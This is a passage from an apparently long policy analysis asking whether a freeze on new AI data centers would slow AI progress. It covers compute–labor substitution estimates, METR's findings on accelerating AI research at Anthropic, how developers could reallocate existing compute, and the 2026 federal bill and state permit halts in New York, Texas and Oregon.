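F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose that both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, so that effort is also 1. Labor then grows tenfold, perhaps because AI systems take over much of the work, while compute stays fixed:

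- Low elasticity, σ = 0.5: F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8
- High elasticity, σ = 2: F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

The difference widens as labor keeps growing:

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never double, however many researchers the company adds. If compute had 70% of the weight instead of half, effort could never exceed about 1.4 times its starting level.

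Whitfill and Wu estimated the actual elasticity using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and they measured how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

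They then changed one assumption, this time supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier training run. Each experiment then becomes more expensive as frontier models grow, even while the price of a FLOP falls. With compute measured in frontier-sized experiments, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

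The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it keeps the number of possible frontier-sized experiments constant over time. The first estimate is also somewhat unstable, since it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

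If AI research depends on frontier-sized experiments, a freeze that stopped frontier training runs from growing would also stop those experiments from needing more compute. A company could then keep running as many as before, and its research effort would stay level. Progress would still tend to slow, because the easiest improvements usually come first and later ones take more effort.

### What METR found at Anthropic

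The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic, which invited METR to examine its internal data (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

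METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

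METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers move faster.

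The public evidence does show how AI was helping. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI assistance. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work.

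At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula above gives roughly the same result, with twelve times the labor producing only twice the progress, but emoji votes are poor evidence for such a precise match. Other measures of individual productivity are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that the eightfold increase still implies that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the code was as good as before, but others at METR disagreed.

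*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR was studying Anthropic, whose spending on compute had been growing fourfold a year, so the finding is weak evidence about what automated research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

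Even with training compute ruled out, the compute used for experiments could still be a cause. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labor alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After allowing for the additional compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speedup to AI, and he concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger than METR's figure implies. His argument is plausible, but it depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute, which is not public.

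### The case that automated researchers would compensate

People who expect automated research to overcome a shortage of compute think that better judgment can replace many experiments. A more capable researcher, human or AI, can reject weak ideas before testing them, find bugs before a run starts, and learn more from each result. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a company that can predict the outcome of a frontier run from a run a thousandth of its size can do a thousand tests with the compute needed for one frontier run.

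Automated researchers can also improve software that takes little compute to test. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries shortened language-model training by 1%. A company barred from adding chips could use many such improvements in place of new hardware.

These savings have limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already reach 50% of its potential, further work can at most double their efficiency. Similarly, if training consists of two necessary steps that each take half the compute, eliminating the compute needed for one only halves the total. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. Progress could therefore speed up for a while, until the remaining work is the kind AI cannot accelerate.

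### The case that scarce compute would hold them back

The opposing view is that AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, so automating research would only add to the untested ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this case by assuming that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute and on how hard new ideas are to find. It applies the model to METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

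In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale also halves time horizon growth. Under the simple growth account, which leaves algorithmic progress unchanged, the pace would instead fall to 78% of the original.

The effect of slower compute growth builds up over time. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. In their projection, agents that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

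Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found, as predicted, that time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the assumption that matters most here, that research labor is not a constraint. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out in advance any acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. Newer theoretical work has not settled the question. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recognizes that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

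Both sides would change their predictions if they knew how well small experiments forecast the results of large runs. Barnett's catalog suggests researchers can discover a great deal with small experiments, while Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest the most valuable discoveries look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish their spending on experimental compute by research area and over time, which would help show how much compute constrains automated research.

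### How a freeze on research compute changes the estimate

Greenblatt's formula gives a middle case between these positions. Suppose that research labor has been growing 2.5-fold a year and research compute fourfold, and that together they produced the sixfold yearly gain in algorithms. In the long run, the growth of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth of research effort. On a logarithmic scale:

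- Effort growth before the freeze: 0.55 × ln 2.5 + 0.45 × ln 4 ≈ 1.13
- Effort growth after the freeze: 0.55 × ln 2.5 ≈ 0.50

Algorithmic progress would eventually fall to about 45% of its former logarithmic rate, or from sixfold to 2.2-fold a year. Because training compute would have stopped growing too, total progress would continue at about a quarter of its original pace:

| What algorithmic progress depends on | Algorithmic gain per year after a freeze | Share of total progress that continues |
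|---|---|---|
| Neither input's growth | 6-fold | 56% |
| Labor and compute, with labor growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.2-fold | 25% |
| Compute alone | Falls toward none | Falls toward 0% |

To keep the sixfold gain, research labor would have to grow 7.8-fold a year. Labs cannot hire people that fast for long, but AI labor might come close. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. If research were fully automated, a sixfold gain in efficiency would allow six times as many AI researchers the next year, short of the 7.8 times required, and progress would slow gradually. Progress might not slow if each new generation of AI researchers were also more capable.

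Cunningham and colleagues used different data to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labor. They estimated that this would require each one-unit gain in AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the increase at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, although they believe it has been rising.

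## What could AI companies still do if no new data centers were built?

Under a construction freeze, AI companies could keep using existing data centers. Roughly 40 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation worldwide by late 2026. A leading developer could train dozens of models a year at 10^26 FLOP each with only a tenth of its share of that compute. A freeze would therefore leave plenty of room for training, but compute would become scarcer as demand grew, and companies would have to choose which uses to cut.

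### How much compute is already running?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation, assuming a chip takes about three months to get from sale to operation. If the number in operation has since grown at the same rate as quarterly chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, it reached about 37 million by early December 2026.

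A second estimate gives a similar total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that more than 60 of the largest sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a worldwide total of about 44 million. This estimate is rough because some of those sites were unfinished and Epoch AI's estimates of its own coverage vary widely.

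Most of these chips are new, since chips from the last two years make up 84% of a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, although the exact lifetime is controversial. Even if owners didn't replace chips that wore out, the world's compute would therefore take years to shrink by much.

The most recent estimates for individual developers are from December 2025. Epoch AI gives these medians and 90% confidence intervals:

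| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or about 38% of the compute then in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded quickly since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling each year.

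### How do developers divide it?

Anthropic has published the most recent figures. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of it went to research and development, and by one estimate less than a third went to serving customers.

In September 2026, Anthropic also broke down its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of it and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are the company's own estimates for a single week, so they may not be typical.

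The 12% figure bears on the previous section's question of whether AI researchers could make up for a freeze. Anthropic could give them up to eight times as much compute without adding chips, but only by taking it from other research, including the experiments the AI researchers would want to run.

The split between research and customers was different in earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. Press reports used by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, a 60/40 split.

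### How many models could one developer train?

Take Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025 and suppose that it never grows. The conversion from the first section gives the amount of training it allows, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization:

- Working speed: 1.19 million × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second
- Output in a year: 9.5 × 10^20 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^28 FLOP

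A tenth of that output is enough for 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and half is enough for 150:

| Share of compute used for training | Runs of 10^26 FLOP per year, 8-bit | Runs of 10^26 FLOP per year, 16-bit | Time for one run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 30 | 15 | 6 months |
| Half | 150 | 75 | 5 weeks |

A tenth of Anthropic's compute allows between 21 and 43 runs at 8-bit precision, using Epoch AI's range for that compute. If the company's compute has grown fourfold since then, as its spending has, every run count in the table should be four times as high and every duration a quarter as long.

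Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so under a freeze the company could still train many times more models of that size than it could use. The last column uses Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model, which the company could also train under a freeze.

A run ten times as large, at 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, would occupy half of this compute for a year, and a run ten times larger still would occupy it for ten years. Training runs will grow tenfold in about 18 months if they keep growing 4.5-fold a year. The freeze would therefore constrain a developer that depends on ever larger runs within a couple of years, but it might not limit training at all for one that keeps improving its models at 10^26 FLOP.

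A developer also wouldn't necessarily have to combine several sites for a large training run. Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, has almost as much computing power as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025, and could complete a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days. But according to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a freeze would end that growth.

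### Moving compute between customers and research

A company's quickest response to a compute shortage is to reallocate the chips it has. Anthropic already holds daily meetings to allocate compute among its uses, according to podcastalpha's *Anthropic is Winning*.

The possible gain for research is modest, though, because research already gets most of the compute. Suppose Anthropic uses two-thirds of its compute for research and one-third to serve customers. If it stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would rise by half. At fourfold growth a year, it would normally gain that much in three and a half months. If OpenAI still split its compute evenly, as in 2025, it could double its research compute, the equivalent of six months of growth at that rate.

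No company could go that far for long, because customers pay for the chips. Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. If Anthropic turned away enough customers to halve its revenue but kept all its chips, compute would cost 116% of revenue, before salaries and other expenses.

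Companies can also shift compute from research to serving customers, and one that is short of money might prefer to. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes making this shift compulsory by capping the share of compute used for research.

### Higher prices and smaller models

A company can free chips without losing revenue by raising its prices. If Anthropic doubled its prices and customers responded by using half as much, revenue would stay the same and half the compute that had served customers would become available for research. In practice, casual users would probably leave and software companies that rely on coding agents would pay more.

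Demand is strong enough that AI companies could plausibly raise their prices. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A freeze would widen that gap. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so cloud companies could take some of the extra revenue by raising their own prices once current contracts end.

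Developers could also stretch a fixed supply of chips by serving customers with smaller models. A model that needs half the compute per answer can handle the same number of requests with half the chips. Another option is to keep the same model and have it reason for less time. As algorithms improve, small models match the abilities of older large ones, so developers could use small models for more tasks as a freeze went on.

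However, a developer that offered only small models would risk losing customers to a competitor with a better one. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that even consumers switch immediately when a new version of Opus comes out, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. The risk would be smaller if every developer faced the same shortage.

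### Renting from others

A developer can also outbid other users of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of that compute serves cloud customers or the companies' own products. The five leading developers used about 38% of operating compute, so they could double their supply by taking over about three-fifths of the rest.

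Even direct competitors rent compute to one another. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. The site had 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025, about a sixth of Anthropic's total at the end of that year. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes the rental agreement as a sign that compute has become a central part of competition among AI developers.

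Leading AI developers could rent more of the world's existing compute without adding to the total. This would weaken a freeze's effect on them and leave less compute for smaller companies, universities and other cloud customers. The five developers cannot all gain by renting from one another.

Owning chips would matter more under a freeze than it does now. Google rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute. As contracts expired, Google could roughly double DeepMind's supply by taking chips back. Companies that rent their chips couldn't do this. A freeze would also help preserve existing compute leads, such as the one OpenAI told investors it has over Anthropic (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*).

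### Replacing the chips in existing buildings

A freeze on new data centers would not stop chip production. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than any of the five developers was using at the end of 2025. With no new buildings to fill, data center owners would have a strong reason to replace older chips with new ones.

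Owners normally keep an old chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. But once power and floor space are scarce, an old chip takes the place of a new one that could do several times as much work. Under a freeze, companies would probably replace working chips early and sell the old ones to anyone with spare power.

OpenAI's own disclosures give some idea of what better chips are worth. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of the company's compute by its reported power gives:

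| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 0.6 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 0.9 million |

OpenAI's compute per gigawatt rose by about a third a year, close to the 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading chips. OpenAI achieved this mainly by adding new capacity, so its growth rate is weak evidence of how quickly an owner could refit an old data center.

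The possible gain from a complete refit is larger, because the average chip in use is well behind the newest. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips provides as much compute as about 3.5 million H100s, nearly four times OpenAI's average per gigawatt at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could then provide the equivalent of about 6.7 million H100s. After that, further upgrades would add compute only as fast as chips improved. At Epoch AI's price of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, the refit would cost about $49 billion, as much as OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

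Upgrading to Rubin chips faces practical obstacles. The chips are only just reaching customers, and every other owner would want them too. Older halls may also lack the liquid cooling and heavy power cables that dense racks need, and an owner might have to shut down a hall to install them. Other gains don't require newer chips. A data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. If an owner reduced that ratio from 2.0 to 1.8, the same grid connection could support 11% more chips.

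### What would a ban on upgrades stop?

A ban on upgrades would stop chip replacement and leave the other responses alone. How much it would add to a construction freeze depends on how large each of them is. The table shows rough upper limits, assuming that research starts with two-thirds of a developer's compute and that compute had been growing fourfold a year:

| Response | Gain in research compute | Equivalent months of growth | Stopped by a ban on upgrades? |
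|---|---|---|---|
| Move all customer compute to research | 1.5-fold | 3.5 | No |
| Raise prices until customers use half as much | 1.25-fold | 2 | No |
| Serve customers with models that need half the compute | 1.25-fold | 2 | No |
| Rent enough to double total compute | 2-fold | 6 | No |
| Replace all chips with Rubins | 3.8-fold | 12 | Yes |

Raising prices and using smaller models would free some of the same compute that a developer would gain by no longer serving customers, so these gains can't be added together. Dropping customers, renting chips and upgrading existing ones could together multiply research compute by at most about eleven, equal to 21 months of growth. If upgrades were banned, the limit would be threefold, or less than ten months of growth.

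Real gains would be smaller because developers need to keep serving their customers, other companies would bid for the same chips, and many buildings now hold newer hardware than they did at the end of 2025. But the comparison suggests a freeze that allows hardware upgrades could take up to about a year longer to restrict research than one that forbids them.

A ban on upgrades would also be harder to enforce. New construction is visible from space, while a chip swap happens indoors and may leave the building's exterior and power draw unchanged. Inspectors would need access to the machines or to reliable sales records. The ban would also need a rule for repairs. Compute would slowly shrink if owners could not replace failed chips. Allowing replacements might let them install faster chips, since manufacturers eventually stop making old models.

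### Who would lose compute first, customers or research?

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that customers would be the first to feel a sudden shortage of compute. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand in April, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. The newsletter longyield adds that Anthropic had tightened its limits in March and that Claude had begun to default to "medium" effort instead of "high". The newsletter's explanation, that the change was meant to save compute, is plausible, but it is commentary rather than direct evidence of Anthropic's reasons.

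Rao said in the podcast interview that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, and that it would protect this minimum even if that left less for customers. Podcast Digest infers that Anthropic imposed usage limits to protect research. The spending figures are consistent with this inference, since the share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell from about 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026. The two figures come from different sources and may define research costs differently, so the fall could be smaller than it looks.

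Limiting customers' usage to keep chips for research makes sense during a short shortage. A developer can impose a usage limit within hours and lift it when more chips arrive, while delaying research may let competitors build a better model. Customers who leave because of the limit may return later for a better model.

A long freeze could make it harder for Anthropic to put research ahead of customers. The company owes billions of dollars for compute, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In 2026 it could accept some unhappy customers because more capacity was on the way. It rented Colossus 1, and by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A freeze would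 block any of that capacity that depended on new buildings. If investors also became less willing to cover losses, Anthropic would have to earn more from the chips it had, and it might shift compute from research to customers.

The share of OpenAI's compute that went to research fell between 2024 and 2025, but its total compute grew more than fourfold, so research got more chips. Under a freeze, using more chips to serve customers would leave fewer for research.

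Those cuts would probably reduce experiments before they reduced final training runs. Final runs of 10^26 FLOP use little of a developer's compute, and experiments use much more. A company short of compute could still release new models on schedule while testing fewer ideas for later ones, so the slowdown in progress might not be visible for some time.

The loss would still be limited if the company kept most of its research compute. If customers' share of compute rose from a third to a half, research compute would fall by a quarter. Sixfold algorithmic progress per year would make up for that in about two months. At the 2.2-fold yearly rate from the previous section's middle case, it would take a little over four months.

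## What do the data center restrictions of 2026 forbid?

No restriction in force is as strict as the complete freeze on new data centers that the estimates so far assume. As of early December 2026, the United States has no national limit on data center construction. New York and Oregon are withholding some of the state permits that large projects need, and Texas did the same for eight weeks in the fall. Some counties and towns have also passed moratoriums. A bill in Congress would stop construction nationwide, and its sponsors, unusually, present it as a pause on AI.

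### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June. Under the bill, the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed" until Congress had passed a list of other laws. The word "proceed" means that work would also have to stop at half-built sites, so the supply of compute would stop growing much sooner than under a ban that spared them.

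A site counts as an AI data center if someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale". It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

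The 20 MW figure is therefore not a minimum size. A 10 MW building that trains AI models could fall under the first test, depending on what "at scale" means, which the bill does not define. The second test does not depend on what a building is used for. Its threshold of 20 kilowatts per rack lies between ordinary racks and Nvidia's much denser ones, so it should identify AI data centers fairly well, but it would also cover a large liquid-cooled site that mines cryptocurrency or runs weather simulations.

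The ban on upgrades would prevent owners from partly offsetting the freeze by installing faster chips. The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, but it counts server racks as part of a data center, so replacing an old rack with a faster one would probably be illegal. It has no rule for replacing chips that fail.

Developers could keep using every data center already in operation, including for training runs of any size. The Department of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The department would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise, jobs and subsidies. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the amount of compute.

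The export provision would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. Those laws would have to cover job losses and the sharing of AI wealth as well as safety, so probably no country would qualify at first. The prohibition would also apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another. Much of its effect would depend on how the Commerce Department treated chips shipped directly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a third country.

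The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure:

- federal review and approval of AI products before their release;
- policies to prevent job losses from AI and to share the industry's wealth with the public;
- that new data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, provide union jobs and have the consent of affected communities.

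One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Some of the conditions are nearly impossible to meet if taken literally, since any large data center does some environmental harm. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law even if the conditions had not been met.

The required safety review applies only to products that a company plans to release. Unless Congress went further, a developer could train a stronger model and use it internally for AI research without approval.

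The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor of the Senate version, which was still in the Commerce Committee at the end of August. The House version has cosponsors, including James McGovern of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, but was also still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). The Associated Press judged from the start that neither chamber was likely to advance the bill, in a report published by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. Another proposal, the Limits to AI Act, followed in November 2026.

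When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, President Trump was trying to speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide* (2026). Even with a faster federal permit, a project generally still needs state and local permits, and the restrictions now in force apply at those levels.

### State restrictions

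The statewide restrictions in New York, Texas and Oregon all came from governors, who instructed state agencies to withhold something that developers need:

| State and date | What the governor halted | Projects affected | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July 14 | Discretionary environmental permits | New sites and expansions of 50 MW or more | When the state completes an environmental study |
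| Texas, August 3 | Approvals of grid connections | All data centers waiting to connect | After an audit |
| Oregon, September 8 | Leases, sales and other uses of state land | Requests not yet approved | July 1, 2027 |
| Texas, September 21 | Air and stormwater permits | All data center projects | Ended by November 16 |
| Oregon, October 9 | Air and water pollution permits | New sites and expansions | July 1, 2027 |

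None of these orders directly forbids construction. A project that already has the relevant permit or does not need one can go ahead. A governor can also withdraw such an order without a legislative vote, as happened in Texas.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order No. 62 applies to permits that environmental officials have discretion to refuse. It does not cover local permits, routine registrations, or applications that officials had declared complete before July 14, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Davis Polk advises developers to consider whether they could reduce a project to less than 50 MW or qualify for an exemption.

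The research exemption could be important for frontier AI because a developer might argue that a data center used only for experiments and training is a research facility. The state might well reject that argument, since the order's examples are quantum computing and biomedical research.

Lawyers also describe the length of the halt differently. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) says it lasts up to one year, while Davis Polk warns clients of an indefinite wait because the halt lasts until the state finishes its environmental study.

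Hochul issued the order instead of acting on a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the legislature had passed on June 4 by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). For one year, the bill would stop state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large sites. The bill had still not reached Hochul by December 2 (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, 2026).

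In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulators and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center that wanted a grid connection and to approve no more of these connections until the audit was finished. The order covered data centers of any size or purpose in ERCOT's queue, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), but Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that it did not apply to sites already operating.

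The queue contained requests for 474 GW of power, about 90% of it for data centers. The data center share is around 14 times the 30 GW that Epoch AI expected all US AI data centers to need by late 2027. Most of the proposed data centers will therefore probably never be built, and an audit could help officials identify the serious requests.

In September, Abbott also ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no permits to data center projects. TCEQ handles stormwater permits for construction sites and the air permits that gas-fired power plants need, so the order made it harder for developers to generate their own power instead of relying on the grid.

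In October, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that TCEQ's automated filing system was still clearing some construction permits despite the freeze. Foxhall (2026) reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* that TCEQ maintained it was following Abbott's directive. The agency then suspended 17 approvals, shut down the electronic system and required paper applications, according to Mesa (2026) in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

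Abbott lost the governor's race to Gina Hinojosa on November 3. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished collecting information, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. One of the first permits was for a gas-fired power plant of about 750 MW for SpaceX's proposed data center at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley.

By November 5, ERCOT had received answers from 433 of 465 projects for the audit. It plans to publish the findings on December 10, and regulators intend to discuss them a week later. ERCOT also wants to publish individual projects' water use, electricity demand and noise levels, but only six of more than 400 have agreed (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*).

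Texas may soon have another freeze, because Hinojosa has called for a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on January 19 and can replace Abbott's directives that day. The regular legislative session ends on May 31, and laws passed in the spring generally take effect on September 1. A freeze that began on her first day might last four to seven months, unless lawmakers acted sooner or failed to agree.

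Since her victory, she has tried to reassure businesses. Mesa quotes her telling CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers." Before the election, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) identified a prolonged freeze on TCEQ permits as the biggest risk to its forecast of US data center construction.

**Oregon.** Governor Tina Kotek began in September by ordering agencies to stop approving new leases, land sales, rights-of-way and similar requests for data centers on property the state controls (Porter 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). Under that order alone, developers could still build on private land.

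In October, Kotek told the state's environmental agency to pause new air and water pollution permits as well. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) describes this as a moratorium in practice. The pause covers permits required by federal and state law, but it doesn't affect projects that need no new pollution permit. The nonprofit Oregon Rural Action had wanted a three-year halt, and the industry criticized Kotek's shorter one. Barkin and colleagues noted that both candidates in Oregon's November governor's race supported a pause.

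**Other states.** At least 15 states had considered moratoriums or similar limits by August, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). Most of these measures had not become law. Hochul's order in July was the first statewide moratorium in the country, so Maine's moratorium bill had not taken effect by then. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race in November after campaigning for a statewide pause.

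### Local moratoriums

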